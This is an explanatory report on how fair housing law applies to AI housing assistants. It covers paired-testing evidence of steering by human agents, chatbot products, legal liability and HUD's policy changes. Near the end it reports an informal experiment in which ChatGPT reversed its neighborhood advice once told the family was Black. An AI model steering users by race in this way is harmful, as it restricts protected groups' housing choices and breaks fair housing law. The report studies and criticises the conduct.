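# Preventing AI Housing Assistants from Steering Buyers and Renters

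## Steering and the assistants that now help people find homes

Steering means guiding home-seekers toward or away from certain places because of their race, religion, family status or another legally protected trait. The Fair Housing Act, passed in 1968, forbids it throughout the United States. For most of the time since, real estate agents and landlords did the steering, but home-seekers now also ask software for help. In *AI Is Changing Home Buying and Renting* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes concerns that artificial intelligence in real estate tools could violate fair housing law.

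A housing assistant is a system that uses a large language model (a program that has learned to write from vast amounts of text) to talk with people looking for a home. Search assistants suggest places or listings to buyers and renters. Leasing assistants answer enquiries and book tours on the landlord's behalf. A real estate agent is a licensed human, although software companies now also call many of their products "agents".

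### What the law calls steering

*They call it steering*, part of an investigation by Newsday, a daily newspaper on Long Island, New York, opens with remarks by local real estate agents. One agent called some communities "not as nice", naming Elmont, most of Hempstead, Roosevelt, Baldwin and Freeport, then softened this to "maybe not as nice in terms of statistics". The remark doesn't mention race, but it becomes steering when an agent uses it to keep white buyers out of those towns while sending equally qualified Black, Hispanic or Asian buyers there.

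The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which administers the Act, spells this out in a regulation. In the text of July 2026, which eCFR's *Discriminatory Conduct Under the Fair Housing Act* reproduces, nobody may use a protected characteristic as a reason to restrict a person's choice of home "by word or conduct" so as to perpetuate segregated housing patterns or to discourage choices in a neighborhood. Four examples follow:

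- discouraging someone from inspecting, buying or renting a home because of their own protected characteristic or that of the neighbors;
- exaggerating a neighborhood's drawbacks, or failing to mention its desirable features;
- telling a buyer that he or she would not be comfortable or compatible with the existing residents;
- assigning someone to a particular section of a development or floor of a building.

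Three of the four forms of steering can happen entirely in conversation, and failing to mention a good feature can be enough. Software that only produces words can therefore steer buyers and renters.

Good intentions do not excuse steering. *Episode 27 of Fair Housing Insiders*, from the Fair Housing Institute, a company that trains housing providers, describes one landlord who encourages a wheelchair user to take the ground floor and another who directs a prospective tenant who speaks no English to an area where she could talk with her neighbors. Both are steering, because the choice belongs to the applicant. A chatbot designed to be considerate could easily make the same mistake.

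Federal law protects seven characteristics: race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. Familial status means having a child under 18 in the household, being pregnant or being in the process of securing custody of a child. According to LawAtlas' *State Fair Housing Protections*, 49 states and the District of Columbia have their own fair housing laws. Common additions are sexual orientation, gender identity and source of income, which means how a tenant pays the rent, including with housing vouchers. The Habitat Group, which publishes newsletters for landlords, estimates that roughly half the states protect only the seven federal characteristics, while others have long covered marital status, age, ancestry or creed. Movement Advancement Project's *Housing Nondiscrimination* (2026) identifies states whose civil rights commissions interpret a ban on sex discrimination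 as covering sexual orientation and gender identity, though the law names neither. An assistant that serves the whole country therefore works under dozens of different lists, and cities add more.

Disparate treatment, a legal idea that recurs in housing disputes, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. One example would be an assistant that suggested poorer suburbs to a Black user than to a white user with the same budget and preferences.

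Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. Under HUD's regulation, a practice's discriminatory effect can establish a violation even if nobody intended the harm.

A discriminatory statement is a notice, advertisement or remark about a sale or rental that indicates a preference or limitation based on a protected characteristic. The regulation covers both spoken and printed statements.

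### The paired test, and what it found about human agents

A home-seeker who meets one agent can't know which homes the agent would have offered someone else. Claudia Aranda, who worked on HUD's latest national study, told Newsday that without overt treatment or discriminatory comments, home-seekers may never have a reason to suspect anything. Researchers can check for differences with a paired test, in which two testers who are alike except for one protected characteristic approach the same provider and record what happens, and the researchers compare their accounts. Paired testing is slow and expensive. Newsday put the price of testing one landlord at $2,400.

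HUD has paid for four national paired-testing studies, in 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012. In the most recent, *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (2013), Turner, Santos and colleagues drew homes at random from recent advertisements in 28 metropolitan areas and sent a white tester and a Black, Hispanic or Asian tester to ask about each one. HUD reports a total of 8,047 paired tests. The researchers matched the testers in each pair on sex and age and assigned both of them finances that clearly qualified them for the home.

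Two visits to the same office can differ by chance, so the researchers rely on a net measure, which is the share of tests in which the white tester was treated better minus the share in which the minority tester was. In a hypothetical example, agents tell the white tester about more homes in 40 of 100 tests and the minority tester about more homes in 28, so the gross rate is 40 percent and the net rate is 12 percentage points. Turner and colleagues treat the net figure as a lower bound because some of the tests it subtracts may reflect real discrimination against the white tester.

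Agents rarely refused an appointment or claimed to have nothing at all. The gap lay in how many homes they mentioned and showed.

| Testers, compared with their white partners | Homes agents told them about | Homes agents showed them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black renters | 11.4% fewer | 4.2% fewer |
| Hispanic renters | 12.5% fewer | 7.5% fewer |
| Asian renters | 9.8% fewer | 6.6% fewer |
| Black buyers | 17.0% fewer | 17.7% fewer |
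| Asian buyers | 15.5% fewer | 18.8% fewer |
| Hispanic buyers | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Another result is relevant to chatbots because a user's name and way of speaking are much of what they have to go on. Independent coders judged each tester's ethnicity from the name and a recording of the voice, the only cues an agent has over the phone. Black and Asian renters whom the coders could readily identify failed to get an appointment significantly more often than minority testers whom the coders took for white.

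The study's results on the racial makeup of neighborhoods look almost reassuring, because the average difference across all tests was less than 2 percentage points in the white share of residents. Agents were more likely to show the whiter neighborhoods to the white tester than to the Black or Asian partner, and in those pairs the difference was about 17 points. In other pairs, the minority tester saw the whiter areas, by 14 to 15 points.

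In *Sorting or Steering*, Christensen and Timmins (2018) used the same HUD data to examine other features of the places agents recommended. Minority testers were shown homes in school zones with considerably lower test scores, in neighborhoods with higher poverty, fewer college-educated families, and more assaults, and nearer to Superfund sites (places on the federal toxic clean-up list) and factories that report toxic releases. The gaps in school scores and assaults came entirely from the Black testers, and the disadvantages were larger for minority families, especially mothers. Since paired testers had the same income on paper and had asked about the same house, neither income nor preference can explain the difference.

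Agents could infer clients' neighborhood preferences from the listing they brought to the first meeting, but tended to discount those preferences when the client was Black. The steering was often stronger when a Black buyer asked about a more expensive home or one in a white neighborhood. Differences in racial makeup could not account for the pollution gap, so a test that checks only whether two users get equally white neighborhoods can miss a good deal of harm.

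The two analyses differ on the number of homes shown. Christensen and Timmins find no statistically significant difference and present this as confirming the HUD report, but that report's summary gives significant gaps for Black and Asian buyers. The paper's argument, however, is about where the homes were. The small average difference in racial makeup also doesn't establish whether steering has increased or decreased over time. The economist John Yinger found that racial steering increased from the 1989 study to the 2012 one while other forms of housing discrimination declined, according to the Maxwell School's *Yinger cited in Newsday article on real estate steering* (2019).

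Newsday's investigation, "Long Island Divided", came out in November 2019 and is much smaller, but it captured the agents on video. Its reporters told WBUR (2019) that they sent 25 testers to meet 93 agents over three years, and that they ran more than 100 tests and counted 86 of them. National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Solutions* (2019) reports that the investigation collected 240 hours of secret recordings and 5,764 listings. Robert Schwemm, a law professor, and Fred Freiberg, who had run testing programs for the Justice Department, evaluated the agents' conduct, according to Newsday's *Undercover investigation reveals evidence of unequal treatment* (2021).

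The reporters told PBS that in 34 of the 86 tests (40 percent), the evidence suggested that the agent had treated the minority tester worse. Newsday's *The perils of house hunting while black* reports such evidence in 19 of 39 tests with Black testers (49 percent). The Daily Beast gives rates of 39 percent in 31 tests with Hispanic testers and 19 percent, or three tests, in 16 with Asian testers. There was evidence of steering specifically in 21 of the 86 tests. Newsday reported that New York State later disciplined Long Island agents.

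These rates are not comparable to HUD's, because Newsday tested in one of the most segregated suburban regions in the country and reported gross rates, without subtracting tests in which the minority tester was treated better. The recordings are valuable because they capture what agents say when they steer buyers, which a national average cannot show.

### The assistants in use in late 2026

Bond (2026) describes a woman moving from Mexico to the Philadelphia area who started by telling ChatGPT what she and her husband wanted. The chatbot suggested Ardmore, Bryn Mawr and Chestnut Hill. The couple chose Ardmore, asked for apartment buildings there that met their requirements, and moved in that August. Nothing suggests that anyone steered them, but a general chatbot did what an agent used to do when it narrowed the metropolitan area to three places before they saw any listings.

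Listing companies have since put their own apps inside such chatbots. Zillow launched one in ChatGPT in October 2025 and said it was the only real estate app there at the time. Apartment List later announced a competing app for renters in *Stop Searching, Start Finding*. In testimony to Congress, Stevens (2025) cited a search for two-bedroom homes in Little Rock under $200,000 as a typical request to the Zillow app.

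How Zillow and ChatGPT divide the work inside the Zillow app affects where steering could occur. Zillow says the app appears when the user begins a message with "Zillow" or when ChatGPT recommends it for a housing question. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, then sends Zillow a request with limited context and no personal information. Zillow sends back listings in a display that it controls, sorted as they would be on its own site, and ChatGPT does not receive the listing data. If this account is accurate, Zillow sorts the homes with little information about the user, and ChatGPT, which has more, decides what to request. The risk of steering would then be mostly in ChatGPT's choice of area and in the conversation around the listings. Zillow says that it and OpenAI have added fair housing instructions, a classifier and continuing tests.

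Listing sites have built their own assistants. Apartments.com Ai, released in June 2026, takes text or speech in 50 languages, and its owner, CoStar Group, likens it to a "trusted rental advisor". The company's announcement, *Apartments.com Launches AI-Powered Conversational Search*, reports that renters who used AI-powered search viewed 61 percent more listings per session and sent 602 percent more enquiries than those who used traditional search. People who choose to chat with a listing site may already be keener to move, so these figures are weak evidence of the tool's effect. RentCafe, another national site, introduced its assistant Ren in 15 cities in April and was preparing to offer it nationwide, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Realtor.com offers buyers RealAssist AI, which runs on Google's Gemini. *Realtor.com Launches RealAssist Conversational Home-Search Experience*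 (Brown, 2026) describes it as guiding buyers from the first search to the closing.

Landlords have assistants too. In *How AI is changing the apartment search*, published by Palo Alto Online in October, Swartz (2026) wrote that renters can increasingly get through much of an apartment hunt "without talking to a person at all". *Rental Chatbots Get It Wrong* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post that summarizes the Palo Alto findings, names two of these assistants. Eva, from the large apartment owner Essex Property Trust, greets prospective renters on its buildings' websites. Zoe, from the listing site Zumper, uses a property's listing to answer questions about the apartment and neighborhood, and helps schedule tours. The post also repeats a claim by EliseAI, which sells leasing assistants, that its platform serves about one in six apartments in the United States.

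One company can serve both renters and landlords. Yardi, a property software firm, owns RentCafe and also sells landlords a leasing assistant, Chat IQ. Yardi's *AI-first leasing* includes a sample conversation in which a prospective renter asks for a pet-friendly two-bedroom with parking under $2,000, and the assistant replies with matching listings and further questions.

The number of people who search this way is less clear. Zumper's own survey, cited by SmarterArticles, found that the share of renters using AI tools in their search rose from 4.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025. Bishop (2026), in *Zillow CEO's reality check on AI agents*, reported in November that Zillow's chief executive, Jeremy Wacksman, doubts that most people will want software to do their house hunting for them. Zillow earns most of its money by connecting shoppers with human agents and with its mortgage business.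 Renters have less choice once the landlord has installed a chatbot. Bisaha (2026), in *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters*, spoke to one who just wanted help from a human.

### The steps of one request

A mother of two with a housing voucher might ask an assistant for a two-bedroom under $2,000 in a quiet area. Her request can pass through six steps, often at more than one company.

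1. Read the user. The assistant takes in her message and anything else it has about her, such as earlier chats or a stored profile. Whatever tells the model who she is (a stated race, a name, a dialect, the voucher) is an identity cue, and steering can start when a cue changes what comes next.
2. Choose areas. She has named no town, so the model may supply some from its own knowledge, with no fixed list to choose from. This is an open-ended recommendation, and the model could name poorer areas to her than to a childless user with the same budget.
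3. Retrieve and rank listings. Software searches a database and puts the results in order. Where a model has to choose from a fixed set of listings, that set is the candidate pool. Homes in some neighborhoods could drop out of the pool or sink to the bottom of her list.
4. Write the answer. The model describes what it found, and it could play up one area's drawbacks, leave out another's good schools, or tell her where she would "fit in".
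5. Deliver advertising. Separate systems decide which homes to promote to her, before or after she asks, and she cannot miss an apartment whose advertisement never reached her.
6. Handle the application. A leasing assistant answers her enquiry and offers a tour, and screening software may then score her as a tenant. The assistant could tell her that the building takes no vouchers, which in many states and cities is itself against the law.

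## The legal tests an assistant's conduct must pass

A home-seeker who believes an assistant steered her can bring three kinds of claim under the Fair Housing Act: that it treated her differently because of a protected characteristic, that it made a discriminatory statement, or that one of its seemingly neutral features had an unjustified disparate impact. Each claim needs different proof. Intent is the hardest thing to prove because software has no motives for a jury to infer.

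### Different treatment

The Act's main prohibitions are in section 3604 of title 42 of the US Code. Subsection (a) forbids anyone to refuse to sell or rent a home, to refuse to negotiate for one, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one because of a protected characteristic. Subsection (b) forbids discrimination in the terms of a sale or rental and in the services that go with it. Both cover every federally protected characteristic except disability, which Congress added in 1988 in subsection (f), with very similar wording.

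The word "steering" does not appear in the Act, but courts treat steering as a way of making a home unavailable, since a buyer who never hears of a house can't bid for it. The regulation on steering, in HUD's *Other prohibited sale and rental conduct*, applies to words and conduct "in connection with seeking, negotiating for, buying or renting a dwelling". The word "seeking" matters for a search assistant, which does most of its work before there is any seller or lease. An assistant that gave some users shorter answers or fewer tour slots could also fall under a neighboring regulation, eCFR's *Discrimination in terms, conditions and privileges and in services and facilities*, which forbids limiting services because of a protected characteristic.

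To win, the plaintiff must show that the defendant restricted her choices or gave her worse service, and did so because of a protected characteristic. A few plaintiffs have direct evidence, such as a recorded remark. For the rest, courts use a method from employment law. The plaintiff first shows that she sought housing, qualified for it and was treated worse than a similar person outside her group. Paired tests are very useful here because they supply that similar person. The defendant then offers a legitimate reason for the treatment, and the plaintiff tries to prove that the reason is a pretext.

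HUD now holds that steering requires both unequal treatment and discriminatory intent, as its assistant secretary in charge of fair housing told the real estate industry in an April 2026 letter (Trainor, 2026). He was disputing the common professional advice that agents should not discuss crime or schools at all. He relied partly on *Village of Bellwood v. Dwivedi* (1990), in which a federal appeals court reasoned that a broker who pushes every customer toward the same neighborhood, whatever their race, is not steering. The National Association of Realtors, the main trade body for agents, agreed that buyers should have access to data on crime and schools, but its *FAQs on Steering, Crime and Schools* warns that courts have sometimes treated racially coded comments on those subjects as evidence of intent.

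An assistant that names different areas when the user's stated race changes has plainly treated users unequally, even on HUD's view. It is harder to say whether anyone intended this. Trainor quotes Justice Alito's concurrence in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a whistleblower case, which says that acting "because of" a factor "necessarily involves an intentional choice". But the Supreme Court's opinion in that case held that the whistleblower did not have to prove retaliatory intent.

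A plaintiff could argue that a system whose output depends on race classifies people by race, so motive is irrelevant. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker had barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, and the Supreme Court held that the policy's protective purpose did not make it neutral. Some appeals courts have applied that reasoning to housing. The software company would reply that managers at Johnson Controls adopted a policy, whereas nobody at the software company decided that Black users should see different suburbs.

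She could also look for intent among the people who built the assistant. For example, engineers may have seen in testing that the answers shifted with race and released the product anyway. A jury might find that damning, but it may not legally prove intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court required proof that officials chose a course because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. It appears unsettled how courts will apply any of this to a language model.

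### Discriminatory statements

Subsection (c) bans discriminatory statements and applies to anyone who makes or publishes one or causes someone else to. The plaintiff has to prove that there was a statement, that it concerned the sale or rental of a dwelling, and that it indicated a discriminatory preference or limitation.

Courts decide what a statement indicates by asking how an ordinary reader or listener would take it. In *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991), a case about housing advertisements that used almost no Black models, a federal appeals court described this reader as "neither the most suspicious nor the most insensitive of our citizenry". The plaintiff doesn't have to prove the speaker's purpose, though it can be relevant evidence. In *Jancik v. HUD* (1995), another appeals court upheld a finding against a landlord who had advertised for a "mature person" and asked callers about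 their race.

This suits claims about chatbots rather well because the evidence is the text itself, usually preserved in a log, and a court can read it without a theory of what a model intends. Trainor treats subsection (c) as another basis for steering claims that require intent, but he does not discuss the ordinary-reader cases in his letter, and a HUD letter cannot overrule them.

The harder element for the plaintiff to prove is the link to a sale or rental. A description of an apartment clearly has that link. If a general chatbot discusses which suburbs are pleasant, its developer can argue that the conversation was about towns, not a particular dwelling. That argument weakens as the conversation moves toward listings, prices and tours.

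### Disparate impact

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act permits claims based on a practice's effects. Lower courts had allowed such claims for decades. A Dallas nonprofit alleged that the state had kept the region segregated by approving too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs.

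HUD had written its own test two years earlier. The test, in section 100.500 of its regulations, passes the burden of proof back and forth:

1. The plaintiff proves that a specific practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect. That can mean disproportionate harm to a protected group, or it can mean creating or reinforcing segregated housing patterns.
2. The defendant proves that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.
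3. The plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest.

*Inclusive Communities* made it harder to get past the initial stage. Under what the Court called a "robust causality requirement", a plaintiff who shows a racial disparity must also identify a policy of the defendant's and show that it caused the disparity. A single decision may not count as a policy. The nonprofit that brought the case lost on this ground in 2016, after the case went back to the trial court. In 2019, in a case against Lincoln Property Company, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, rejected a challenge to landlords who refused housing vouchers because the plaintiff had not adequately alleged that the refusals caused the racial disparity.

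A claim over an assistant's conduct depends heavily on what the plaintiff names as the policy. "The model is biased" is probably too vague. An instruction to the model, a ranking formula, or a decision to feed stored profiles into recommendations would be far more specific. Causation might then be easier to prove than in a case against a landlord, since engineers can switch off one component, rerun the same requests and measure what changes. But usually only the company can run that test, and the plaintiff has to allege enough about the cause to survive an early motion to dismiss before a court orders the company to open its records.

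### One reply under all three tests

Suppose a user writes, "I'm a Black mother of two, where should I look?" and the assistant names five areas. Her message discloses her race, her sex and, if the children are under 18, her familial status. Having two children may be a good reason to suggest more bedrooms. But nothing in the message is a reason to suggest a Black neighborhood or a poorer one, because she hasn't said whom she wants to live near.

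When an assistant recommends five areas to a user whose message includes the word "Black", the list proves very little on its own. The user needs to know what the assistant would have told someone else. Suppose an expert sends her message 200 times as written and 200 times without that word, each time in a new conversation. On average, four of the five areas are majority Black and have weaker schools when the word is included, compared with only one when it is removed. (These numbers are invented.) Repetition matters because a model can give the same person two different lists, and the company will certainly say so.

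Those numbers would make her different-treatment claim strong on everything except intent. The company could call the shift personalization and say that many users like having neighbors of their own background. But that is an assumption about her based on race, and it is close to telling a buyer that she would not be comfortable elsewhere, which HUD's regulation lists as an example of steering. A better defense might be that no home became unavailable, because she could ask again or open the map and browse every listing in the region, as few clients of an agent could in 1968. But the regulation also covers discouragement and the failure to mention a place's attractions, and a user who trusts the list may never open the map.

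Her claim about a discriminatory statement would depend on the wording. An ordinary reader probably wouldn't see a preference in a bare list of five towns, but likely would if the assistant introduced them as places where a Black mother would "feel at home". Describing a building as ideal for couples without children would raise the same problem for her familial status, even if the model had copied the phrase from old advertisements.

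Disparate impact applies to neutral rules, so it fits poorly when the word "Black" changes the assistant's answer. It is more useful when a renter never mentions her race. Suppose the company recommends areas where users with similar profiles ended up renting. She would need data on many users to show that this rule sends Black mothers to poorer areas than other users with the same budget. The company would answer that the rule predicts what people want. She could then try to show that budget, commute and number of bedrooms predict it nearly as well, which would seriously weaken the company's defense. She could also argue that a rule that learns from past moves reproduces the segregation in them, which counts as a discriminatory effect under HUD's test even without a comparison of individual users.

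Two of the three claims don't require a plaintiff to prove intent. For the third, different treatment, she has to persuade a court that it is enough to show the assistant's conduct depended on race, or find a person who knowingly chose that treatment.

### Who answers for the reply

Software cannot be a defendant. HUD's regulations, in a copy published by Lexaris, make a person directly liable for their own conduct that results in a discriminatory housing practice. A person is also directly liable for failing to correct discrimination by an employee or agent that they knew or should have known about, and for failing to stop a third party's discrimination when they had the power to do so. An employer or principal is vicariously liable for what its agents do on its behalf, even if it did not know about it.

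The leading case on vicarious liability is *Meyer v. Holley* (2003). A salesman for a California real estate company allegedly blocked an interracial couple from buying a house, and the couple sued both the company and its owner. The Supreme Court held that ordinary agency rules apply, so the company is liable for its salesman's conduct, but the owner is not personally liable merely because he owns the company.

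The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a chatbot isn't an agent in this legal sense. That should help plaintiffs, because what a landlord does through an instrument is arguably the landlord's own conduct.

Landlords therefore face the most legal risk. A leasing assistant answers questions about a building's apartments under the building's name, and a landlord who bought it from a vendor is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the vendor. The contract with the vendor may decide which of them ultimately pays, but it doesn't bind a renter who sues.

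Brokerages are similarly responsible for their agents. An agent who emails a client a chatbot's list of five suburbs has recommended those suburbs. California's real estate commissioner can also discipline a broker for failing to supervise salespeople reasonably, which presumably includes supervising the chatbot output they send.

Section 3604 doesn't limit liability to owners. Subsection (a) applies to anyone who makes a home unavailable, and subsection (c) applies to anyone who makes or publishes a discriminatory statement. A listing site that runs its own search assistant could be liable under either, even though it owns no homes.

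A vendor's legal position is less certain, since it may never deal with the renter under its own name. Plaintiffs have tested whether vendors can be held liable by suing the makers of tenant-screening software directly, as in the SafeRent and CoreLogic cases. A vendor that designs the conversation, writes the instructions and decides which enquiries get a tour is harder to describe as a mere supplier than one that sells an unconfigured tool.

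The developer of the underlying model may be directly or only distantly involved in a reply. When a user asks ChatGPT where to live, OpenAI runs the product that answers. But if a landlord's vendor uses the same model with its own instructions, OpenAI may know nothing about the building or the renter, and a plaintiff would struggle to show that OpenAI committed the discrimination or could have corrected it. Several companies can be liable for one reply. In the Zillow app, for instance, ChatGPT may choose the area and Zillow the listings, and a plaintiff would probably sue both and let them argue over who caused what.

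### Section 230 and whose words they are

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from liability for what other people post. A court may not treat the service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A site that helped create the offending material therefore loses the protection.

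The best-known housing case on Section 230 immunity involved Roommates.com, which matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for one. Before using the site, subscribers had to select their sex, their sexual orientation, whether they would bring children, and what they wanted in a roommate from menus. The site used the answers to decide whose profiles each person could see. In 2008 the federal appeals court for the western states held that Section 230 did not protect the questions, the profiles the site built from the answers, or the searches that filtered by those answers. The site kept its immunity for what subscribers wrote in an open-ended "Additional Comments" box.

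Roommates.com ultimately won in 2012, when the same court ruled that the Fair Housing Act does not govern whom people choose to share their own home with, so the site had not violated it by helping them choose. That ruling concerns roommates and does not protect a service that recommends whole apartments. It also left the court's 2008 reasoning on immunity intact. Craigslist, which simply let users post their own housing advertisements, kept its immunity in a separate 2008 decision by the appeals court in Chicago.

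Section 230 seems not to protect a housing assistant whenever it writes its own sentences, because no landlord or subscriber supplied words like "you'd feel at home in these five suburbs". Justice Gorsuch made a similar point about AI-generated text during the argument of *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, and the two legislators who wrote Section 230, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does not cover generative AI. These statements do not bind a court. Defendants can reply that a model only recombines what other people wrote, in response to what the user typed. That reply is convincing if the assistant repeats a landlord's listing word for word, but much less so if it adds its own judgment.

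Ranked listings are harder to classify because other people wrote the listings but the company chose their order. Appeals courts disagree about recommendation algorithms in general. *Force v. Facebook* (2019) treated them as a way of publishing other people's material, while *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech. Under the 2008 Roommates.com decision, a company that used protected characteristics to rank listings would probably be open to liability either way.

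A company that accepts its assistant's words as its own might invoke the First Amendment. Trainor warns that banning agents from discussing schools or crime would raise grave constitutional concerns. But the Supreme Court has long allowed governments to forbid advertising for illegal transactions, as it did in *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), a case about job advertisements sorted by sex. The First Amendment defense would also contradict any earlier claim by the company that the words were somebody else's.

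### HUD's retreat from disparate impact

In January 2026, HUD proposed deleting its disparate impact test, along with the sentence in its regulations that allows liability without discriminatory intent (HUD, 2026). HUD had adopted the test in 2013 and replaced it in 2020 with a version meant to reflect *Inclusive Communities*. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked that version before it took effect, and HUD restored the original in 2023.

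HUD gives a political reason and a legal one. The political reason is an April 2025 executive order in which President Trump told agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible, arguing that it creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" wherever outcomes differ. The legal reason is *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. HUD concludes that its test carries no special weight in court, that case law has developed without it, and that judges should work out the standard themselves.

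Opponents deny that the test is out of date. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) and other organizations wrote that the test properly codifies what courts, including the Supreme Court in *Inclusive Communities*, had already decided. The ACLU (2026) called the proposal part of a broader series of attacks on civil rights protections. Twenty-four attorneys general also objected, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Joins Coalition Opposing Rollback of Crucial Fair Housing Regulations* (2026).

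The complaint about a presumption is hard to reconcile with the test, which makes the plaintiff prove that a particular practice caused the harm before the defendant has to justify anything. HUD's argument from *Loper Bright* is better, but if it is right, repeal should change little in court. Lawyers who write for housing providers say much the same. Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, tells providers to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects and doubts that the change will ease their burdens much. The more likely problem is inconsistency. Lehman (2026) points out in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that courts would have to decide when such claims are viable without guidance from the regulations. A company with one assistant for the whole country might then face a different test in each federal circuit.

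HUD had apparently not completed the repeal by the autumn of 2026. In July its regulations still provided for liability based on effects, and in mid-September Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, still described the administration as moving to eliminate the standard. The Justice Department had already rescinded its disparate impact rules for recipients of federal money in December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. Cooley's *HUD Clarifies Scope of Fair Housing Act's Steering Prohibition* notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also removed the standard from its main fair lending regulation.

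HUD has also withdrawn some of its guidance on AI. In spring 2024 it published two guidance documents, one on targeted digital advertising and one on tenant screening (National Mortgage News, *HUD releases guidance on risk in using AI for advertising*). HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) confirms that the advertising document ceased to apply on September 17, 2025. The tenant-screening document is not among the eight listed in that notice. HUD announced more withdrawals in July 2026. NLIHC's *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* does not mention tenant screening in its summary of them, but the summary is not a full list. It would be unwise to rely on the screening guidance without checking whether it still applies.

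The withdrawal changed no one's legal duties, because the guidance was never binding. HUD's notice confirms that people can still sue in federal or state court within two years of the discrimination. Companies did lose the federal government's most specific account of how the Act applies to their software. Several agencies had taken the position in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing law applies to automated systems as it does to other practices. That is still the natural reading of section 3604, which doesn't mention technology.

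### Weaker federal enforcement, and the states

HUD's enforcement has shrunk. Government Executive (2026) reported that HUD memos from September 2025 gave priority to cases with clear evidence of intentional discrimination. HUD's political leadership must now approve a detailed memorandum before staff can bring a charge or settle a case, according to the National Association of Realtors' *HUD Withdraws Fair Housing Guidance Documents* (2025). In a court complaint, the Massachusetts Attorney General and other states alleged that HUD had cut nearly all of its fair housing office's staff and charged almost no new cases in 2025. These allegations are difficult to check because HUD refuses to publish its data.

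The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) gives the best available count of housing discrimination complaints. Private fair housing groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 in 2025, down 13 percent from 24,001 the year before. HUD and the Justice Department declined to supply figures for the first time since the series began in 1996, so the count uses Justice Department cases from the department's website and excludes HUD and the state agencies HUD funds. The drop is not good evidence that discrimination fell, because some of the private groups closed temporarily after the administration tried to cut their funding, and most reduced their services. Fewer people are now available to run the repeated comparisons that someone steered by a chatbot would need for her case.

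HUD also tried to limit state fair housing enforcement. It pays state and local agencies to investigate housing complaints, and in September 2025 it threatened to drop those that enforced protections beyond the federal list, such as source of income and sexual orientation. The Colorado Attorney General's *Weiser challenging Trump administration's attack on state fair housing laws* adds that HUD barred the agencies from pursuing disparate impact claims. Sixteen states and the District of Columbia sued in March 2026, arguing that the federal Act sets minimum protections that states may exceed (Orrick, 2026). The states obtained relief from the funding conditions that September, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Secures Full Victory In Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration's Attack* (2026).

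A week later, fourteen attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, published a joint statement. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* maintains that unjustified disparate impacts remain illegal and that neither the president nor a federal agency can change a statute by order or memo. The guidance creates no new duties, but a company can take it as notice of what these offices intend to enforce.

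Some states have the disparate impact standard in their own law, which a repeal by HUD would not change. California's Government Code makes a housing practice unlawful if it has an unjustified discriminatory effect, regardless of intent. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules that cover housing. An assistant that answers a renter in Los Angeles or Newark has to meet these state standards.

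## How a model turns identity into a choice of neighborhood

When a home-seeker names no town, a search assistant has to choose which places to recommend, and its choices depend on what the model has learned about those places. Elizabeth Delmelle, who teaches city planning at the University of Pennsylvania, showed how this can go wrong in an informal ChatGPT experiment described in The Pennsylvania Gazette. She asked whether Kensington, in Philadelphia, was a good place to raise small children, and the answer was no for most of it. When she asked about West Philadelphia, the response gave her boundaries to stay within and advised against the southern end of Kingsessing. She then wrote that she was really helping a friend's family, who were Black, and asked whether that changed the advice. ChatGPT's new answer was that Kensington was a fine option and that Kingsessing, with its long history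 as a majority-Black neighborhood, could be a wonderful place to live.

This is only one conversation, and Delmelle's last question practically invited a different answer. Still, the family's race was the only new fact, and Kingsessing's streets and schools were the same in both replies.

### Where the associations come from

A language model learns by predicting the next words in a very large amount of text. That text mentions some neighborhoods alongside Black churches and others alongside young professionals or immigrant groceries, and the model learns these associations along with the place names. Every word in a request influences which words the model is likely to produce next, so the word "Black" can make it more likely to name neighborhoods that writers often describe as Black, even if nobody wrote a rule that sends Black users there.

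Inman's *Will chatbots make housing discrimination worse* (2023) describes how a user's questions about race earlier in a conversation influenced a chatbot's home search.

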